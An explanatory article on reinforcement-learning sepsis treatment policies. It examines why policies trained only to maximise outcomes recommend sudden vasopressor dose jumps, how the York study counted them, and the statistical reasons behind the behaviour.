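# Treatment policies learned without safety constraints, and the sudden dose changes they can recommend

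## How a dosing policy is learned from hospital records

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a recommended treatment, such as a drug dose. One way to produce such a rule is reinforcement learning, in which a computer program searches for the decisions that earn the highest total score, and researchers choose what earns points. In medicine, the score usually represents survival or recovery, and the program learns from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. If the score rewards only good outcomes, nothing in the training directly penalizes a policy for recommending no drug at one step and the highest dose at the next. Much of the research on this problem concerns sepsis.

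### Sepsis and the two treatments in question

Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international guideline, define sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. They estimate that it causes about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the more dangerous form, the circulation begins to fail. Besides treating the infection, doctors then restore blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, followed by a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. It recommends norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and an initial target of 65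 millimetres of mercury for mean arterial pressure. Staff adjust the dose to keep the patient near that target.

How much of each treatment to give is much less settled. The panel rates the evidence for the 30-millilitre figure as low-certainty, and for patients who still have poor circulation afterwards it accepts giving further fluid either generously or sparingly. This gap drew machine learning researchers to the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) chose reinforcement learning because the medical literature contains no agreed standard of good treatment, and so no correct answers for a program to copy. This method needs only a record of what doctors did and how the patient fared, and in principle it can find a good strategy in a mixture of good and bad decisions.

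Their system, a neural network, is one of two that later safety studies often revisit. The other is the AI Clinician, which *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* presented in 2018. Matthieu Komorowski and Leo Celi worked on both systems.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning divides a patient's stay into steps. The *state* at each step is the set of facts the program receives about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment for that step. The patient then moves to a new state, and the step has a *reward*, a number that is positive for a good development and negative for a bad one. A *policy* assigns an action to every state.

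The mathematics relies on the Markov property, the assumption that a patient's next state depends only on the present state and action. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) explained in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that the AI Clinician therefore ignores the patient's previous states when it chooses an action, so it could go against usual practice and recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose.

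The program is designed to maximise the total reward over the rest of the stay. Later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones, and the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), sets how much less. The AI Clinician used 0.99, so a reward of 100 eighteen steps ahead counts as 100 × 0.99¹⁸, or about 83. With a value this close to 1, a death at the end of the stay counts nearly as much as an early one.

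The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the estimated total discounted future reward if a patient in state s receives action a and the policy makes every later decision. Once the program has Q-values for every action, its policy is to recommend the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning, the method behind the 2017 network, estimates these values by repeated correction. It takes recorded steps, each of which consists of a state s, the action a that the patient received, the reward r and the next state s′. For each step it compares its present estimate Q(s, a) with a target:

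r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

- r is the reward that the step earned.
- γ is the discount factor.
- s′ is the state in which the patient arrived.
- a′ stands for any action available in s′, and "max" picks out the largest Q-value among them.

The target is therefore the reward just earned plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In an invented example, the step earned −0.5 and the best next action has a Q-value of 9. With γ at 0.99, the target is −0.5 + 0.99 × 9, or 8.41. If the program's estimate for Q(s, a) is 7, training raises it towards 8.41. Over many thousands of corrections, information about who lived and who died spreads backwards from the last step of each stay to the first. The maximum covers every action available in s′, whatever dose the patient received in s.

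### Learning without trying anything on patients

The sepsis systems use *offline* reinforcement learning, which works from past records only. A program can learn a board game by making bad moves and trying again, but nobody can let one experiment with vasopressors in intensive care. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, an earlier version of the same project, that a truly optimal policy is hard to learn because the program cannot explore. If doctors almost never gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the records hold little evidence of its effect.

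Researchers use the term *clinician policy* for the doses that doctors actually gave. The records come from many doctors with different habits, but treating their doses as a single policy lets researchers compare them with the learned policy.

Both systems learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Raghu and colleagues drew 17,898 patients with sepsis from it, of whom 2,315 died. The records are irregular because staff measure blood pressure much more often than laboratory values and change infusion rates whenever the patient needs it. Both teams therefore grouped the data into four-hour *time bins*. Within each bin, they averaged or summed the measurements, added up the fluid and kept only the highest vasopressor dose. A 72-hour stay becomes at most eighteen steps. Four hours is a long time in septic shock. In *Understanding the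 Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded that the interval was "quite coarse" and described it as an initial trade-off between the available data and the ability to model rapid changes.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how well an untried policy would do. It typically gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose what the policy would have chosen. By this method, the AI Clinician's policy had a median value of 84.5 and the clinician policy 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. Such estimates can be badly wrong, however, and Raghu and colleagues warned in their second paper that their own might not be reliable.

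### The grid of 25 actions

Both systems recommend a volume of fluid and a dose of vasopressor together. Raghu and colleagues divided each into five levels. Level 0 means none, and levels 1 to 4 each cover a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records, from smallest to largest. This gives 25 possible combinations. The AI Clinician used the same scheme.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), a study led from the University of York, rebuilt the 2017 network and printed the grid with its vasopressor doses. The doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, with other vasopressors converted to the equivalent amount of norepinephrine. The actions are numbered from 0 to 24.

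| | Vasopressor level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median dose | 0 | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.786 |
| Fluid level 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fluid level 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Fluid level 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Fluid level 3 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Fluid level 4 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

The levels are very unevenly spaced. Level 1 covers doses below 0.08, and level 4 covers doses from 0.45 to just over 1. The median dose in level 1 is only 0.04 above no drug, while the median in level 4 is more than 0.5 above the median in level 3. Researchers treat a recommended level as its median dose, so a move from no drug to level 4 is a change of 0.786 in a single step. Jia and colleagues found such moves far more often in their learned policy than in the clinicians' records.

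The learning program estimates a Q-value for each of the 25 actions. It treats the dose levels as labels, with nothing built in to represent level 4 as further from level 0 than level 1 is.

### The AI Clinician: a table of patient states

The AI Clinician starts from 48 variables for each patient in each time bin, including vital signs, laboratory values, and the fluids and vasopressors received. A clustering algorithm groups these patient snapshots by similarity into 750 states. Two more states represent death and discharge. For each state and action, the researchers then counted how often patients moved to each possible next state. If 100 patients in one state received action 7 and 20 of them moved to another particular state, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.2.

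With a complete table, the program can use *policy iteration* instead of Q-learning. It starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under that policy, and switches to a better action wherever the table offers one. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing. The program receives a reward only at the end of the stay, +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not.

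Komorowski and colleagues later tested how well the table matched reality. They used it to simulate 2.5 million patient stays under the clinician policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This close agreement applies to the doses that doctors gave. A policy that chooses different doses relies on parts of the table based on fewer patients, which the simulation did not test.

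### The 2017 system: a deep Q-network

Raghu and colleagues replaced the 750 groups with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that takes a patient's measurements as 48 numbers and outputs 25 Q-values, one for each action in the grid. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the Q-learning targets. The network keeps detail that clustering discards, so two patients with slightly different blood pressures can get different Q-values even if the AI Clinician would have put them in the same group. The published list of inputs, however, contains no vasopressor dose.

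Taking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance, so the researchers used two copies of the network, one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate its value. They also split each Q-value into a part for the patient's condition and a part for the choice of treatment, because a patient who is about to go home will do well on almost any dose.

In the first version the reward came only at the end, as in the AI Clinician: +15 for a patient who survived and −15 for one who died. Rewards this rare make learning slow. The second version kept them and added a smaller reward at every earlier step, which depends on two measures of illness. One is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rises as organs fail. The other is lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. The formula is

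−0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

Tanh flattens large changes, so a change in lactate can raise or lower the reward by at most 2 in one step. If a patient's SOFA score rises by two points and lactate by one unit, the reward for that step is −0.25 − 1.52, or about −1.77. If both fall by the same amounts, the reward is about +1.77. A one-unit change in lactate outweighs a twelve-point change in SOFA score. The researchers chose the constants so that these intermediate rewards would not outweigh the final reward of ±15.

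In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023) lists several successors, including methods that account for the patient's history and methods that switch between two kinds of policy. The grid has outlasted both systems, and *Smart Imitator* (2025) still compares doctors with learned policies across the same 25 combinations.

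### What "unconstrained" means

An *unconstrained policy* is trained only to maximise its reward, with no explicit limit or penalty on unsafe doses or dose changes. The two sepsis systems learn policies of this kind. Their reward formulas draw on survival, SOFA and lactate, but have no term for the size of a dose change. No rule limits how much the dose may change from one step to the next, so a policy can recommend going straight from no drug to the highest dose. It can still learn that such a jump is harmful, but only if the records show that patients did worse after one.

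Two features of the original designs resemble such limits. Raghu and colleagues trained their network with a penalty on Q-values beyond ±20, which keeps the estimates numerically reasonable but does not restrict the doses. The AI Clinician's designers removed transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the data, so that the system could choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and they described this as a safety measure. This filter does exclude actions that were rare in a given state, but in 237 of the 750 states no more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the action that the system recommended. The filter also applies to each state separately. If doctors often gave no vasopressor in one state and often gave the highest dose in another, it allows both actions, and so allows a jump between them when a patient moves from the first state to the second.

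Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that the AI Clinician's original reward depended on survival at 90 days. They later added an explicit constraint by subtracting points for decisions they had defined in advance as unsafe. Jia and colleagues penalised large changes in vasopressor dose.

A policy's accuracy is separate from whether it limits dose changes. An inaccurate policy has the wrong Q-values, usually because there are too few data or the state leaves out something important. Raghu and colleagues reported this kind of problem in patients with SOFA scores above 15. They had few examples of these patients, the policy performed worse for them, and they advised against relying on it in such cases. More records of very sick patients might have improved the policy, but they would not have added a limit on dose changes,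 because the objective didn't include one. Conversely, a policy can obey a strict limit on every dose change and still gradually raise the dose in a patient who needs less.

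## A sepsis policy that moved between no drug and the highest dose

In 2020, Yan Jia and colleagues at the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary measured how often an unconstrained sepsis policy recommends a sudden dose change. They ran their version of the 2017 deep Q-network on the records of 2,160 patients. For 35% of the patients, the policy recommended changing the vasopressor dose from nothing to the highest level, or back, in a single step, while doctors made such a change for only 2.6%.

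### The rebuilt network

The team took its patients from MIMIC-III and divided them into groups of 20,938 to train the network, 2,149 to tune its settings and 2,160 to test it. They call this an 80/10/10 split, although the numbers are closer to 83/8.5/8.5. They also describe the patients as the cohort from the earlier work, but the groups total 25,247 people, compared with 17,898 in the 2017 paper, and the two papers list different exclusion criteria. The York figures therefore describe a network that is closely related to the 2017 network but not identical to it.

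The researchers made two main changes to the 2017 version. They based the final reward on whether the patient was alive after 90 days instead of on survival in hospital, because some patients who are unlikely to recover choose to go home. They also removed the input that counts the patient's time steps in treatment, which left 47 inputs. They argued that doctors would not stop treating someone just because treatment had gone on for a long time. They left the actions and the rest of the reward unchanged.

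Before looking at dose changes, Jia and colleagues repeated a check from the 2017 paper. They took the difference between the recommended dose and the doctor's dose at each step, then looked at how mortality varied with that difference. Mortality was lowest where the two doses matched, which they took as a sign that the policy was effective. This is fairly weak evidence, since patients who are less ill tend to need no vasopressor and also tend to survive. The check also could not have revealed a sudden change, because it compares two doses at the same step rather than doses at successive steps.

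The policy also recommended vasopressors 38% of the time, while doctors gave them 15% of the time. Jia and colleagues considered this consistent with both earlier systems, but Raghu and colleagues had described their own policy as using vasopressors sparingly, much as doctors did. So the rebuilt network may differ from the original in the kind of behaviour that the York team later counted.

### The largest change for each patient

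The measure is simple. For each patient, the researchers took the vasopressor dose at every step, calculated the absolute change from each dose to the next, and kept the largest:

largest change = max |dₜ − dₜ₋₁|

Here dₜ is the median dose of the level at step t, in micrograms per kilogram per minute. If one patient's doses are 0, 0.135, 0.135, 0.786 and 0.27, the changes are 0.135, 0, 0.651 and 0.516, and the largest is 0.651. The largest possible change is 0.786, for a move between level 0 and level 4 in either direction.

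| | Doses that doctors gave | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a change of 0.786 | 57 of 2,160 (2.6%) | 756 of 2,160 (35%) |
| Share of time with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% |

A year later, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) reported the same comparison as the number of patients with a change above 0.75. The count was again 756 for the policy, but 60 for the doctors. With median doses, the two definitions should pick out the same patients. Neither paper explains the three extra ones, but the difference is too small to affect the result. Both papers also report a modified policy, trained to avoid these jumps, which produced them in 170 patients.

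Part of the gap between the policy and the doctors comes from the policy's heavier use of vasopressors. A patient who never receives the drug cannot have a jump, and some of the test patients never received any. But heavier use alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the policy recommended vasopressors about two and a half times as often as doctors gave them, while thirteen times as many patients had a jump under its recommendations. In some patients, the doctors' largest dose change was greater than the policy's.

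Jia and colleagues judged a change of 0.786 dangerous by comparing it with ordinary doses of norepinephrine. Doctors usually regard a dose above 0.5 as high and rarely go above 1.0. A move from level 0 to level 4 therefore takes a patient from no drug to well into the high range in one step.

### Large changes that the count leaves out

A threshold of 0.75 catches only one of the ten possible moves between different levels. The four moves that involve level 4 are:

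- level 0 to level 4: a change of 0.786
- level 1 to level 4: a change of 0.746
- level 2 to level 4: a change of 0.651
- level 3 to level 4: a change of 0.516

The other six moves are all 0.27 or less. A patient whose dose rises from 0.04 to 0.786 has almost the same increase as one who starts with no drug, but the change isn't counted because it is 0.004 short of the threshold. A policy could reduce its total to zero by recommending level 1 wherever it now recommends no drug, and still alternate between level 1 and the highest level at every step.

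Using medians adds another error. A doctor who starts a patient on 0.45, the bottom of level 4, has changed the dose by 0.45, but the count records the change as 0.786. If another doctor raises a dose from 0.05 to 1.0, a change of 0.95, the count records it as 0.746 and leaves the patient out. The doctors' total of 57 may therefore include some moderate changes and miss some very large ones.

The threshold seems to have been chosen as a round number just below the largest change the dose grid allows, rather than from evidence about how large a change harms patients. Later work cites a study that links doses above 0.75 with higher mortality, but that threshold applies to the dose itself, so a patient whose dose rises slowly to 0.8 would pass it without any sudden change.

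### Nobody followed the recommendations

Unlike the doctors' doses, the policy's doses are not a sequence that patients actually received. For each time bin in a patient's record, the program recommended a dose for the state in that bin. It then moved to the next state in the record, which resulted from the doctor's treatment. Jia and colleagues list the vasopressors received among the inputs, so even the program's information about the drug came from the doctor's treatment.

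Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 54 and is receiving norepinephrine at 0.135. The policy recommends 0.786, but the doctor keeps the dose at 0.135 and gives more fluid. Four hours later the pressure has risen to 68, so the policy recommends no vasopressor. The two recommendations differ by 0.786, so this patient is counted among the 756, although the actual dose never changed. If the patient had received 0.786, the pressure four hours later might have been much higher, and the second recommendation would have been based on a different state.

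This can distort the count in either direction. In the example, the policy changed its recommendation because the doctor's fluid had helped the patient recover, and a patient on 0.786 might have kept a steadier dose. But following the policy could also cause swings that do not appear in the records. A high dose raises the pressure, the policy stops the drug, the pressure falls, and the policy recommends the high dose again. This cycle cannot start while a doctor keeps the patient steady. The 35% is therefore not an estimate of how many patients would have had a sudden dose change if the policy had set their doses.

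The figure of about a third of patients is closer to an estimate of what a doctor would see on a screen. Jia and colleagues planned for the system to advise doctors, who would choose a dose, look at the program's recommendation and then make the final decision. If doctors mostly kept to their own doses, their patients' states would be much like those in the records, and for about a third of patients the program's advice would at some point switch between no drug and the highest dose level. The more often doctors accepted the advice, the less the records would resemble the patients they were treating.

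Such a doctor would probably compare the new recommendation with the dose already running, not with the previous recommendation. In the example, the first recommendation is 0.651 above the running dose and the second is 0.135 below it, so neither difference exceeds 0.75. It is not entirely clear which comparison the York team made. They describe the count in terms of the recommendation changing from one step to the next. But the penalty in their modified policy subtracts "the vasopressor dose in the previous step", which in training data would naturally be the doctor's dose.

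Researchers in this field often test policies only on past records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) includes a table of earlier treatment policies, which labels several systems that recommend sepsis treatment or sedation "Retrospective evaluation only". To learn what happens when someone follows a policy, researchers need to test it on patients or in a simulator where each dose affects the next state.

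### A change between bins is not always a change at the pump

Each four-hour bin keeps only the highest vasopressor dose, so two neighbouring bins can differ greatly even if staff changed the infusion slowly.

Suppose a patient receives no vasopressor from 8 a.m. to noon. A nurse then starts norepinephrine at 0.05 and raises it by 0.05 every fifteen minutes, reaching 0.8 at 3.45 p.m. The dose never changes by more than 0.05 at a time, but the record shows 0 in the first bin and 0.8 in the second, which counts as a jump from level 0 to level 4. Binning can also hide abrupt changes. If an infusion at 0.6 stops for ten minutes and restarts at the same rate, the highest dose in that bin is still 0.6, so the record doesn't show the interruption.

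A level 4 recommendation specifies the peak dose for a four-hour period, but not how to reach it. A nurse could raise the dose in small steps, while an automatic pump might go straight to the peak. The York result shows that the recommended peak often changed by 0.786 between neighbouring bins, but how abruptly the patient's dose would change depends on how staff or a machine carried out the recommendation.

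Researchers still use this definition. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, also take the highest vasopressor dose in each bin and sort it into five levels with almost the same boundaries. Of the thirteen earlier sepsis studies in their table, ten used only four-hour bins. Sun and Tang trained policies with bins of one, two, four and eight hours. In one of their two training set-ups, the policies with one- and two-hour bins performed best overall under off-policy evaluation.

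Counting the moves between level 0 and level 4 in those policies would show how much the York result depends on bin length. Shorter bins divide each stay into more steps, which gives more chances for a jump. They also make a gradual change less likely to look sudden, because less time passes between steps.

### Other ways to measure abruptness

The York measure keeps one number per patient, so one jump in a three-day stay counts the same as ten. Three further measures would help:

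- *Number of jumps*: how many changes in the patient's stay are above the threshold.
- *Total variation*: the sum of all the changes, ignoring whether each is up or down.
- *Reversals*: how often the dose switches from rising to falling or from falling to rising, ignoring steps with no change.

The table applies them to four invented patients, each with eight bins, or 32 hours of treatment.

| Patient | Dose in each bin | Largest change | Jumps above 0.75 | Total variation | Reversals |
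|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.786, 0.786, 0.786, 0.27, 0.135, 0 | 0.786 | 1 | 1.572 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0.786, 0, 0.786, 0, 0.786, 0, 0 | 0.786 | 6 | 4.716 | 5 |
| C | 0.04, 0.786, 0.04, 0.786, 0.04, 0.786, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.746 | 0 | 4.476 | 5 |
| D | 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27, 0.786, 0.27, 0.135, 0 | 0.516 | 0 | 1.572 | 1 |

For patient A, the changes are 0, 0.786, 0, 0, 0.516, 0.135 and 0.135, which add up to 1.572. By the York measure, A and B are equally bad, although A starts the drug abruptly once and then comes off it gradually, while B goes on and off the highest dose three times. C is nearly as unstable as B but does not count under this measure.

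Total variation separates B and C from the other two, but it gives A and D the same score, because a rise of 0.786 adds up to the same amount in one step or in four. The largest change distinguishes A from D. Counting reversals has the opposite weakness to a high threshold, because a dose that alternates between 0 and 0.04 has as many reversals as one that alternates between 0 and 0.786. Researchers would need to set a minimum size for a change to count. They would also need to divide total variation by the number of steps, or patients would look worse merely for staying in hospital longer.

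Jia and colleagues plotted the largest change for every test patient, which shows more than the single threshold does. They also published their code, so other researchers with access to MIMIC-III could calculate all of these measures for the same network.

### Later studies

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) comes closest to a replication. It examined a sepsis policy that another group published in 2022. That policy uses DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that recommends a dose on a continuous scale instead of choosing from a grid. The records again came from MIMIC-III, in four-hour bins.

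| | Doctors | DDPG policy |
|---|---|---|
| Doses above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Doses above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Changes above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% |
| Changes above 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% |

Almost all of the policy's dose changes above 0.75 are also above 0.9. This suggests that sudden changes also occur with methods other than deep Q-networks and on grids without a gap below the top level.

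The percentages are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues present them as proportions of recommended doses, while the York figures are proportions of patients. But a change above 0.75 must start or end at a dose above 0.75, and each dose is part of at most two changes. If 7.44% of doses are that high, at most about 15% of changes can be that large, or slightly more because a stay has one fewer change than it has doses. The 21% would be possible only if most stays lasted just a few steps. It would make sense as a share of patients, and the doctors' 2.45% would then be close to York's 2.6%. Whatever the unit, the policy makes far more sudden changes than the doctors do, but the 21% and the 35% should not be compared directly.

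No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the count on newer data or with a newer algorithm, so the York figures remain a 2020 result about one network and one hospital's records. Recent studies tend to define safety in other ways. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, kept the 25 actions and MIMIC-III but measured how far each recommended dose was from the doctor's dose at the same step, and how often the two agreed on extreme treatments, which was about 98% of the time. Average distance from the doctor's dose is a poor measure of jumps, because a policy that always recommends 0.3 too much has the same average as one that alternates between 0.6 too much and no error. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) applies its safety limit to lactate, with a cutoff of 8.5 millimoles per litre, and includes a penalty in the reward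 for using too much vasopressor.

*POLAR* (2025) compares how policies distribute their doses at successive stages of treatment, and reports that one of the older methods recommended dangerously large vasopressor doses at the first stage. This comparison can reveal an excessive dose but not a sudden change. If half the patients receive no drug and half receive 0.786 at each of two stages, every patient may have stayed on the same dose or switched to the other one.

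*Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the York concern. It warns that doctors distrust these systems because they may recommend "inoperable dosing decisions". The policies were trained on the newer MIMIC-IV database and eICU, another collection of intensive care records. In one design, the policy chooses a small step up or down from the current dose, so it cannot recommend a large jump. The other designs let the policy choose any norepinephrine dose up to 0.5. Their largest possible change is therefore 0.5, so repeating the York count on these policies would require a threshold lower than 0.75.

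## Why maximising outcomes alone can produce sudden dose changes

A policy that learns from patients' outcomes can be expected to avoid harmful sudden dose changes only if the state includes the previous dose, the records contain enough jumps, and the harm appears in the outcomes that the reward measures. Under those conditions, more patients would die after a jump, the Q-values of abrupt doses would fall, and the policy should stop recommending them without an explicit rule. The sepsis systems only partly meet these conditions.

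### What a policy needs in order to learn that jumps are harmful

A dose of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute is a jump for a patient on no drug but no change for a patient already receiving it. A Q-value can reflect this difference only if the state includes the previous dose. Otherwise, it is an average over everyone in that state who received the dose. Suppose 100 patients in one state received the top dose, of whom 90 were already on it and 10 were on no drug. If the jump from no drug lowers a patient's future reward by 2 points, the average reduction over the group is only 0.2 points, and the Q-value is the same for all 100 patients.

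The published inputs of the 2017 network do not include the vasopressor dose. The AI Clinician's inputs do, but its clustering can put patients on different doses into the same state. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how doctors respond to the system's advice, describes these states as "memoryless". In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues point out that two patients with identical measurements may be in very different condition if only one has been treated. They therefore added the previous 12 hours of doses to their system's state. But including the dose is not enough. Jia and colleagues listed the vasopressors received among their inputs, and their policy still recommended a jump for 35% of patients.

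The records also contain few jumps. Doctors moved between no drug and the top level in 57 of York's 2,160 test patients. At that rate, about 550 of the 20,938 training patients would have had a jump, some starting the drug and others stopping it. If 22.5% of patients died, as in the AI Clinician's data, chance alone would typically move the death rate in a group of 550 by about 1.8 percentage points. The program could easily fail to detect a one-point increase in the risk of death caused by jumps.

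Some harms would not affect the reward at all. The York reward depends on survival at 90 days, the SOFA score and lactate, so a surge in blood pressure that passed within half an hour might not change it. A small effect on survival would also be hard to detect. The reward is 30 points higher for survival than for death, so a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of death lowers the expected reward by 0.3. A one-unit change in lactate, which can happen for many reasons, changes the reward by about 1.5.

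### Two doses with almost the same value

When the reward includes no penalty for changing the dose, a very small difference in Q-value can cause a very large change in treatment. In this invented example, a patient moves from state 1 to state 2.

| | Q-value of no drug | Q-value of top dose | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 8.02 | 8.00 | No drug |
| State 2 | 8.00 | 8.03 | Top dose |

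The recommended dose jumps by 0.786 for a gain of 0.03 points. Survival is worth 30 points more than death, so that gain is equivalent to one extra survivor in a thousand patients.

With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of dose change, the policy no longer recommends the jump in state 2. The jump is 0.786 units, so the penalty is about 0.079, which lowers the value of the top dose from 8.03 to 7.951. Staying on no drug incurs no penalty and is still worth 8.00. Any penalty above about 0.038 per unit would have the same effect. If the patient badly needed the drug and the top dose was worth 8.50 before the penalty, the policy would still recommend the jump with a penalty of 0.1 per unit. This example is simplified, because in real training the penalty would also change the Q-values, which include penalties for later dose changes.

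The *action gap* is the difference between the best and second-best Q-values in a state. Small gaps seem to be common. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.04 in one measurement, and notes that when gaps are small, minor changes in the values can rapidly change which action is best.

The way Q-values are calculated gives a reason to expect small gaps between doses in sepsis treatment. Q-values assume the best possible decisions from the next step on, so two doses have similar Q-values whenever they lead to next states of similar value. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in a sepsis policy that makes a decision every hour. The policy's nine actions had similar values in stable patients, but the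 values spread apart as patients deteriorated, and the vasopressor actions had the highest values. The paper explains that the policy can easily reverse a mistake an hour later in a stable patient, while a wrong dose can do irreversible harm in a critical patient.

That explanation assumes that the policy can reverse a dose without penalty. It could give a stable patient a high dose for an hour and then stop it, and the reward would not penalise either change. The values may therefore be so close partly because the reward ignores dose changes. Nanayakkara and colleagues also observed that their policy adjusted treatment less often in a patient who died than in one who survived, which they attributed to dying patients spending longer in critical states. The difference also fits the idea that recommendations are less steady when they have little effect on the outcome, although the comparison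 shows only two patients.

Estimation error makes the problem worse. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) gives an example in which a small error in the Q-values makes a policy choose the worst action. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) shows that even errors that average to zero make the choice unstable when the gap between the actions' Q-values is small.

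Suppose that in two successive states, the true value of giving no drug is 0.03 higher than that of giving the top dose, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy will pick the wrong dose about 42% of the time in each state. It will recommend different doses in the two states about 49% of the time, although the right choice is the same in both. An error of 0.1 is tiny on a scale from −15 to +15. In a real network, errors in similar states tend to be similar, so the recommendation would probably switch less often.

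Such mistakes lose little reward, but if changing the dose is harmful in a way that the reward does not measure, the patient can lose much more than the program's calculation shows, and training does almost nothing to correct this. Mathematicians who study Q-learning have often regarded the mistakes as harmless because they lose so little reward. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that when the gap between two actions is small, a program is more likely to confuse them but loses little by doing so. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) likewise concludes that the program "should not worry" about a very small gap.

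Similar behaviour appears outside medicine. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) describes a program that plays the video game Pong well but needlessly shakes its bat up and down, and a simulated car that keeps switching between lane changes and speed changes. Both keep changing their actions even though successive states differ only slightly. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that such oscillation can cause safety problems in severe cases.

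### Do the records show what a dose does?

Differences in outcome between doses will be hard to estimate if the records contain little information about the effects of treatment. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested whether records contain this information, using data on 33,779 patients from two intensive care databases. They trained 81 neural networks to predict how a patient's severity of illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some networks received the patient's measurements and the doses that doctors went on to give, some only the measurements, and some only the doses.

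Networks trained on the real doses predicted severity scores about as well as networks that were not. The researchers then replaced the real doses in the test data with zeros or shuffled them among patients. The typical prediction error varied by no more than 0.1 standard deviations for SOFA and 0.05 for the other two severity scores.

Vasopressors may still have an effect. Doctors raise the dose when blood pressure falls, so much of the information in the dose may already be in the measurements. Park and colleagues also suggested that doctors may choose from a narrow range of safe doses with similar results, that their method of filling in missing data may have made patients look too alike, or that the networks failed to learn how to use the doses. They described the results as preliminary. A second test showed that the networks could not predict the doses well from the measurements, so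 doctors did vary their treatment to some extent, but this variation made little measurable difference to severity.

If the same is true of the records used to learn the sepsis policies, small differences between Q-values may be mostly noise. This is an inference, because Park and colleagues predicted severity scores and did not calculate Q-values or count dose changes.

### Dose levels without an order

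Dividing doses into a few levels makes small adjustments larger than they need to be. On the York grid, a patient on level 3 who needs slightly more drug can only move to level 4, a change of 0.516. But coarse levels alone cannot explain a move from no drug to level 4, because levels 1 to 3 are also available.

A more likely problem is that the network treats the dose levels as unordered labels, so errors can give the lowest and highest levels higher values than those between them. In state 2 of the worked example, levels 1 to 3 might have Q-values of 7.97, 7.95 and 7.99. A doctor would be surprised if no drug and the maximum dose were both better than every dose in between, but the network doesn't prevent this pattern. No study seems to have measured how often it occurs. It also cannot be the only cause of sudden dose changes, because the continuous-dose policy that Fang and colleagues examined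 recommended them too.

### Rarely tried doses can look too good

Maximising tends to pick values that are too high by chance, especially for rarely tried doses, because a few lucky patients can raise the average for such a dose a lot. The second copy of the 2017 network was meant to reduce this tendency.

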